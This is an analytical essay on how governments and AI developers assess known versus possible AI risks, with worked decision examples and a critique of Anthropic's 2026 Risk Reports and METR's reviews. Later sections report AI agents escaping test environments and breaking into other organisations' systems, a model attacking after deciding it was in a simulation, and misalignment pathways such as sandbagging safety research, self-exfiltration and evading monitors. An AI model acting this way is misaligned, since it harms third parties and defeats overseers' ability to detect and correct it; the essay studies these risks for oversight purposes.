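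Past success can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

A high standard of evidence can also delay action on known harms. Casper and colleagues quote the technology adviser Jacob Helberg, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. An official who agreed with him might fund work on neither known nor possible risks. Casper and colleagues compare such arguments with the tobacco industry's long campaign against regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

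Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation. But they see weak evidence as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence.

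Without process rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault could be used against a company in court. They consider these rules a light burden, partly because the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Independent risk assessments could be expensive for smaller developers, but a rule can exempt models below a certain size or cost.

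The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for model registration, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these. Defenders of the rule can reply that a bias in the evidence doesn't show how large the missing risks are. Incident reports might narrow the range for p, but until they do, the government still has to choose between A and B.

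### Avoid the most expected harm

An official can instead choose whichever measure prevents more expected harm. The moral case for this rule is that a life counts equally whether the threat to it is familiar or new. A government that always dealt with demonstrated harms first would give less protection to people threatened by new kinds of harm.

The official needs a single value for p, and how they weight the three estimates can decide whether A or B is better. If they weight 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally, the average is 0.37% and B is worth $185 million a year. If the weights are 90%, 9% and 1%, the average is 0.028% and B is worth only $14 million a year, so A is better.

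Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt the probabilities, and they argue that people can't be sure whether some policies would help or harm. Measure B might keep a model away from attackers, but it might also stop power companies from using the model to find flaws in their own systems. If B were equally likely to cut the chance of an attack by half or raise it by half, it would save nothing on average, whatever the value of p.

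Under this method, people can also make a measure look more valuable by imagining a larger disaster. A measure that halved a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $1,000 trillion would be worth $500 million a year, as much as B at the highest estimate. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the measure would be worth only $5 million a year, and evidence is unlikely to show which probability is right.

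Defenders can reply, as they do about forecasting, that every decision implies a probability. If B works as intended, the official only has to judge whether p is above or below 0.1%. But a result that depends on tiny probabilities and enormous losses is a reason to examine the scenario, but not enough reason by itself to spend the money.

### Take precautions against irreversible harm

The precautionary principle supports acting against a grave danger before the evidence is complete. According to a recital in the EU's Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues), the principle is particularly important for systemic risks that developers can't yet assess fully because scientific data are missing or poor. Signatories recognise that they should look ahead when identifying such risks by considering current trends in model adoption and development. The recital supports including possible risks in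 an assessment but doesn't specify how much effort to devote to them.

Defenders of precaution argue that the government can lift the limits if measure B proves unnecessary, having lost some money and useful work. But if it does nothing and the attack kills thousands of people, it can't undo those deaths.

The rule's result therefore depends on what the $100 billion loss consists of. If it is mostly damaged equipment and lost business, people can rebuild, so precaution gives little reason to prefer B. If it includes many deaths, the rule favours B even when p is well below 0.1%. Some harm from hiring tools, such as years of exclusion from an occupation, is also hard to reverse, so the rule doesn't always favour possible risks over known ones.

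In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification when a government restricts activity before harm has occurred. They want an even stronger one when the restrictions fall on people who didn't cause the harm, or when the government bypasses normal lawmaking. Measure B would restrict developers and law-abiding customers, so it would need substantial justification even if a legislature passed it.

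Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as their main historical example of the harm precaution can do. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and government decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. The example also gives some support to the case for precaution, because the government was able to reverse its mistake.

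A government can make precaution easier to reverse by giving measure B an expiry date and stating in advance what evidence would justify renewing it. That would also meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters of restrictions say where they would stop.

### Choose measures that work in many futures

In robust decision making, a method RAND researchers helped develop, planners test each option against many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then try to find an option that does tolerably well in most of those futures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend favoring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

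Applying this rule, the government might look for a third option. Suppose measure C pays for spare transformers and repair crews, and costs the same as A or B. It saves $35 million a year after ordinary storms and would reduce the damage from the attack by 30%. The expected savings per year would be:

| Yearly chance of the attack | A: audits | B: limits on access | C: transformers and crews |
|---|---|---|---|
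| 0.01% | $50 million | $5 million | $38 million |
| 0.1% | $50 million | $50 million | $65 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $500 million | $335 million |

C saves at least two-thirds as much as the best measure in every row. A and B each save only a tenth as much as the best measure in one row.

The result depends on how the government defines "tolerably well". In dollars rather than shares, B never falls more than $45 million short of the best measure, while C falls $165 million short in the last row. A planner who wanted to minimise the largest shortfall would therefore choose B. The choice of futures also matters, since adding one in which limits on access don't work would count against B.

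A defender of the method can reply that it still reduces the disagreement. C is better than A when p is above 0.05% and better than B when p is below 0.175%. Two officials who both think p lies between those figures can agree on C, even if one's estimate is three times the other's.

*Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to government. It argues for keeping options open across a broad range of scenarios, because there is a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. For example, a government could hire technical staff now and decide later whether to limit access to models. The staff would be useful even if AI progress slowed. New legal powers carry more risk, because a later government could use them for other purposes.

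### Build general resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience the centre of AI policy. They use Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Measure C builds resilience because the spare transformers limit the damage from an attack even if no one knows in advance which model the attackers will use.

The history of cybersecurity partly supports this approach. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Companies made their software safer and paid people to report flaws. Automated tools for finding flaws became important to defenders, even though attackers could use them too. They also argue that freely available models are only months behind the best ones,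 so measures like B gain little time.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to make policy and technical defences, for example by funding research and hiring experts in government;
- adopting defences that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
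- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, for example through open models and a variety of regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so by their own account resilience still involves some bets about the future.

Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most of the other measures work against harms from AI, because many of the examples come from other fields. They also consider it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Resilience would not help after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

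Another objection is that if taxpayers buy all the spare transformers, developers will have no more reason to be careful than before. Kolt (2024) argues that developers underinvest in safety because of competition and because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. A government could partly correct this by making developers liable for some of the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that many of these measures are useful even without AI. A government that buys spare transformers will benefit after the next storm even if no attack comes. A government that follows the rule therefore chooses C, if it can carry the measure out. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is hard in the United States, because resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict AI companies much more easily.

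### When to pay for better evidence first

Now suppose that only A and B are available, but the government can also spend its first year's budget on a study that would establish p. It could then fund neither measure until the second year. An official thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The expected savings are:

- with A, $50 million a year;
- with B, 0.9 × $5 million + 0.1 × $500 million = $54.5 million a year;
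- with the better measure for whichever value the study finds, 0.9 × $50 million + 0.1 × $500 million = $95 million a year.

Knowing p is therefore worth $95 million − $54.5 million = $40.5 million a year. Over two years, the study is a mistake, because the government would save only $95 million after waiting for the results, compared with $109 million if it chose B immediately. Over three years, the study is better than either measure, with expected savings of $190 million compared with $163.5 million for B and $150 million for A.

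Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one gave the right answer only 80% of the time, expected savings would fall from $95 million to about $78 million a year. The government would then do better with the study only if its decision lasted at least four years.

The same study would be a poor choice for an official with different beliefs. If p is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, B is already worth $185 million a year, and knowing p adds only $15 million. The government would need more than 12 years after the study to recover the savings it gave up in the first year. If every credible estimate were above 0.1%, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would choose B whatever the study found.

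Often the government doesn't have to wait for a study's results before acting. If the study cost $5 million and could run alongside a measure, the official in the first example should pay for both. The case for starting B at once is also stronger if the attack would kill people, because the calculation counts only money.

No study could establish p exactly, but researchers can investigate steps it depends on, for example by running the trial attacks on realistic networks suggested earlier. They could also study how criminals use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor identify as a serious gap.

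### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the common objection that work on possible catastrophes draws attention away from harms people already suffer. In three online survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, reported its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

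The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

This is good evidence against one version of the objection, that people who worry about extinction will worry less about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about governments and research funders. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a government can't spend the same money on both. The experiments also measured how people respond to headlines, not how legislators spend their time after years of debate.

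The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the result to support the broader claim that concern about one danger from AI usually goes together with concern about others. This is plausible for public opinion, but establishing it for policy would require examining budgets and laws.

Describing known harms may even win more support for action on both known and possible risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when messages describe more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Some of the researchers work for an advocacy group, the Seismic Foundation, so other researchers should repeat their tests. If the findings hold, a campaign for better incident reporting might attract more support by describing rejected job applicants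 than by describing a blackout.

### Measures that reduce both kinds of risk

Some measures reduce both harms that already occur and harms that may never occur. The table gives examples from the sources above, applied to the cases used here.

| Measure | Harm that already occurs | Possible harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups and networks divided into sections | Ransomware attacks on hospitals and small firms | One attack that spreads through several power companies | Small organisations may lack the money and staff |
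| Incident reports that include the number of uses | Unequal rejection by hiring tools | An unprecedented attack, if reports reveal its early steps | Companies may not notice or admit incidents |
| Independent audits that cover many employers | Unequal rejection by a single employer | Exclusion from a whole occupation | Auditors need data from every employer |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Faults that a vendor hides from customers | Dangerous behaviour that a developer hides before release | Someone inside has to recognise the danger |
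| Screening of DNA orders | Orders for dangerous material by people who don't use AI | An epidemic that someone causes with AI's help | Buyers may find a supplier that doesn't screen |

People who disagree about catastrophic risk can support many of these measures for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that both sides already favoured transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had not yet taken concrete action on these measures.

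An assessor should count the benefits against both kinds of risk before comparing a shared measure with a specialised one. In the example, if the assessor counted only the storms, C would save $35 million a year and rank below A. Counting the possible attack adds $30 million when p is 0.1%, which puts C ahead.

Shared measures don't remove the need to choose, though. Spare transformers won't help a woman whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects, so a government that buys C still has to find separate money for better hiring audits.

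## Checking an assessment against what happens

A government that pays for hiring audits can count wrongful rejections again a year later and see whether its estimate was right. It can't check its estimate of the chance of a long blackout this way, because a year without one is likely whether the estimate is right or ten times too low. Assessors therefore have to check things that happen more often than the disaster, such as single steps that could lead to it, safeguard failures, and their own smaller predictions.

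### Monitoring, near misses and scored predictions

The most direct check is to watch how people use a system after its release. METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the EU's Code has a separate part on this "post-market monitoring", with headings for monitoring methods and independent external assessors.

In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described activity it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, cyber operations and biological misuse. It chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so an assessor can learn from them what attackers now try, but can't calculate how often misuse occurs. The report also can't include misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

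A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did little or none. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) might escape its test environment and reach a power company's computers without damaging anything. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. As with incident databases, the count depends partly on how willing people are to report, so a rise may mean that controls have got worse or that staff are reporting more honestly.

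Assessors can also score their predictions. Suppose a developer lists 20 unwelcome events for the coming year, such as attackers taking over a vetted customer's account, and gives each a 5% chance. It should expect about one of them to happen. If four happen, the 5% estimate was probably too low, because four or more would happen only about 1.6% of the time if the estimate were right and the events were independent.

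The Brier score measures the error as the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. With four events out of 20, the developer scores 0.18, while a rival who had said 20% for each would score 0.16. The score can't be calculated if the developer wrote "unlikely" 20 times instead of giving numerical probabilities.

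### Anthropic's two Risk Reports

Anthropic published two company-wide assessments in 2026, six months apart, so readers can compare them with each other and with what happened. The first, the February *Risk Report*, covers the company's safeguards and the abilities of all its models, including those it runs only internally. It is limited to four catastrophic threats.

For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, then rates the risk in words. It considers both its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other developers' systems already pose, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It can't play down the second risk by pointing to its rivals.

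| Threat | Rating in February | What Anthropic had changed by August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible | Raised the rating to low and renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Rated it low, with less confidence |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Decided that the February risk had really been low |
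| New kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Rewrote the capability threshold |

Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", but the ratings carry no probabilities, and the company has mixed up the two lowest. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document on its Mythos 5 model because the summary had called the alignment risk "low" and a later section called it "very low". To use invented limits, if "very low" had meant below 1 in 10,000 and "low" below 1 in 1,000, readers could tell how far a rating had moved.

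The February report describes two situations that would deserve very different ratings. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on monitoring, if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That is closer to the second situation, so Anthropic's case now depends more on its evidence about goals and monitoring.

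The February rating for known weapons was corrected because a safeguard wasn't working. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside companies held some 133 million exchanges there. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs, so monitoring the logs could not have revealed the gap.

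Anthropic later had a model search the raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although this result depends on how many harmful requests the model failed to flag. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also concluded that other such problems probably exist. In February it had not considered that harm could arise on these platforms.

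### How the August report divides misalignment harm

A model is misaligned, roughly, when it acts or reasons in a way that a reasonable person who understood everything would call unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, examines eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, which fall into four pairs:

- a model holds back effort on safety research across the board, or undermines particular projects;
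- it hides flaws in code to help later misaligned models, or corrupts the data that will train them;
- it copies itself out of the company and operates alone, or keeps running inside without permission;
- it undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then separates three types of misalignment: the known type, an unknown type that would appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and an unknown type that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each type,

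expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share that safeguards fail to prevent

| Type | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm | Low, taken together with the chance | Low |

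This table is a clear improvement on a single rating, because a critic can dispute one cell. But most of the cells depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at concealing what they do. If a model could hide misaligned behaviour, its absence in tests would prove little about any row. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic concedes this.

The formula also covers only the eight pathways. Anthropic argues separately that its list is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. thezvi doubts that the list is sufficient, because Anthropic both chose the pathways and prepared its defences against them. Success against those eight is weak evidence that the defences would work against a ninth. A fairer test would use a pathway that the safeguards' designers had never seen.

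Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the change. The incidents were evidence that agents and safeguards could behave in ways developers hadn't expected, so The Next Web draws too sharp a contrast when it describes the increase as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. Greater uncertainty can also raise an estimate by itself, because the highest values an assessor considers possible pull up the average.

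### Why confidence fell as tests saturated

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. If one model completes 96 of 100 tasks and its successor completes 98, the successor may be slightly better or far better, and the test can't show which.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests of whether its models could automate AI research no longer registered improvements. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, according to a news report on Webull.

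An assessor could see Model 2 as a small or a large advance on Mythos 5, depending on which of the remaining measures they trusted. thezvi reports that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability, a lead he equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

### What METR accepted and disputed

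METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the report's conclusion that the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But METR found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. Most of the tests had already saturated by February, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

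The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents would have given that answer whether they put the chance at 1% or 49%, so even 16 identical answers couldn't establish a very low risk.

Five survey participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their views, but didn't follow up with those whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short of it, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone, but warned that following up only the worrying answers can bias a result.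 The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the danger.

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI research could speed up dramatically if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

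METR agreed with the rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a whole field. There will be no evidence from public use for Model 2, since it isn't available to the public. METR's conclusion also doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had begun assessing before METR finished. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

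METR saw some non-public material, and Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it. The veto power makes a published review weaker evidence, because readers would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared.

The August report got less scrutiny. In April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports, but The Next Web found that it had not used that power. METR reviewed the misalignment section, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. As before, Anthropic held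 a veto but removed nothing. METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 check the draft, with access to staff messages, internal documents and code. The 24-minute review described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized the company for removing all mention of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The model had more access than METR, but it was reviewing an assessment of itself by the company that trained it. Outsiders therefore shouldn't rely on its approval, though they can use its specific criticisms as leads.

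### When agents left their tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began rereading its test transcripts and found similar cases. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Representative Casar's office. The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the cases.

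OpenAI had listed this risk in general terms, and its failure was in monitoring. Anthropic's February report came less close to describing the risk. None of its eight pathways involves a model breaking into an unrelated company during a test, and its four threats don't include cyberattacks. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but finds the omission odd. The nearest category, sabotage, was rated "very low but not negligible".

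No catastrophe occurred, so that rating was not wrong, but the incidents did count against part of the reasoning Anthropic still used in August. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt (an invented figure), they will catch at least one of ten attempts about 97% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that all ten attempts happen where nobody is watching, the figure falls to 78%. thezvi asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice, given that it missed the real incidents.

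Anthropic also changed its explanation. It first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to thezvi's later post, it walked back that position. One model had recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and the model still attacked. Anthropic now calls the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise.

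If a wrong setting was the whole cause, correcting it would remove most of the risk. But if the model is also willing to attack when it has good reason to think the targets are real, the same thing could happen in other tests and in ordinary use.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and starting to rewrite its safety framework. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also added the safety reviews described earlier, including one before a model moves from research to internal use. That review would catch some problems sooner, but a dangerous test could still take place earlier, while the model is in research.

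By October, the risk appeared in the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company told investors four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. A year earlier, an assessor could only have argued that agents might do this, but it is now a known risk, and someone could estimate its rate. thezvi mentions three break-ins and 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access, which would be about one break-in per 47,000 cases. That rate is rough and describes tests on particular models.

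Only the break-ins have become a known risk. A catastrophe that begins with a break-in is still a possible risk, although there is now direct evidence for its first step.

### How far one near miss should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose the network model's developer believes there is a 5% chance that its controls on test agents are weak. It expects a near miss in any year with 60% probability if they are weak and 10% if they are sound (all figures in this example are invented). After one near miss, the chance that the controls are weak is

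(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

The developer should raise its estimate of the chance that its controls are weak from 5% to 24%, which means they are still probably sound. If weak controls carry a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident and sound ones a 0.1% chance, the overall yearly chance nearly triples, from about 0.2% to 0.56%.

| What the developer learns in a year | Chance that controls are weak | Chance of a serious accident in a year |
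|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 0.20% |
| One near miss | 24% | 0.56% |
| No near miss, and it would have noticed any | 2.3% | 0.14% |
| No near miss reported, but weak controls come with poor monitoring | 4.8% | 0.19% |

The last row shows what happens if a developer with weak controls notices only 20% of its near misses, while one with sound controls notices 90%. A clean record is then almost no evidence of sound controls, because the developers most likely to have near misses are also the least likely to notice them. Anthropic's record between April and July 2026 looked clean in this way.

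The update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, here 60% to 10%, not on how frightening the event was. If even sound controls produced a near miss in half of all years, one near miss would raise the 5% to only about 6%. A second near miss with a separate cause would raise the 24% to about 65%, but one caused by the same wrong setting should change the estimate very little.

### Signs of a poor assessment

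A risk rating that never changes is a warning sign when the system, its users and its safeguards are all changing. But a rating can also stay the same because the definition behind it has changed. In February, Anthropic's definition of the sabotage threat included "more innocent mistakes" by models in high-stakes situations. By August, it excluded honest mistakes, as thezvi notes. In May, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It said in August that its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a reader who saw only whether a model had crossed the threshold would miss the change. When a company revises a definition, it can avoid this problem by rating the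 risk once under both versions.

An assessment should also state in advance what would change it. The network model's developer could promise to redo its estimate if an agent reaches an outside system in more than 1 in 100,000 tests, or if any such event goes unnoticed for a week (both limits are made up for illustration). Without such a commitment, people argue about what an incident means after it has happened, when the company has most reason to play it down.

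Assessors often assume that safeguards work because they worked when someone tested them. To check, a developer can plant 50 harmless imitation attacks in its logs and count how many the monitors find. If they find 45, they miss about 10% of attacks like those. The developer must also check that every route to the model passes through the monitors. Anthropic's biological filters could have passed any quality test while 50,000 people used a route where the filters never ran.

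A reviewer needs enough access to find a mistake and enough independence to publish it. A reader can check who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and who could stop publication. METR wants future vetoes over publication to cover only sensitive information. It also says the terms of its reviews should change now that Anthropic has promised independent evaluators more access.

Entry N4 in the specimen register covers the risk that the network model attacks machines outside its task. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, the developer should raise the grade of this risk from reasonably foreseeable to known and cite those incidents. In the entry on isolation from the internet, the developer should also replace "testers are still trying to break it" with the date when someone last confirmed that every test machine was cut off.
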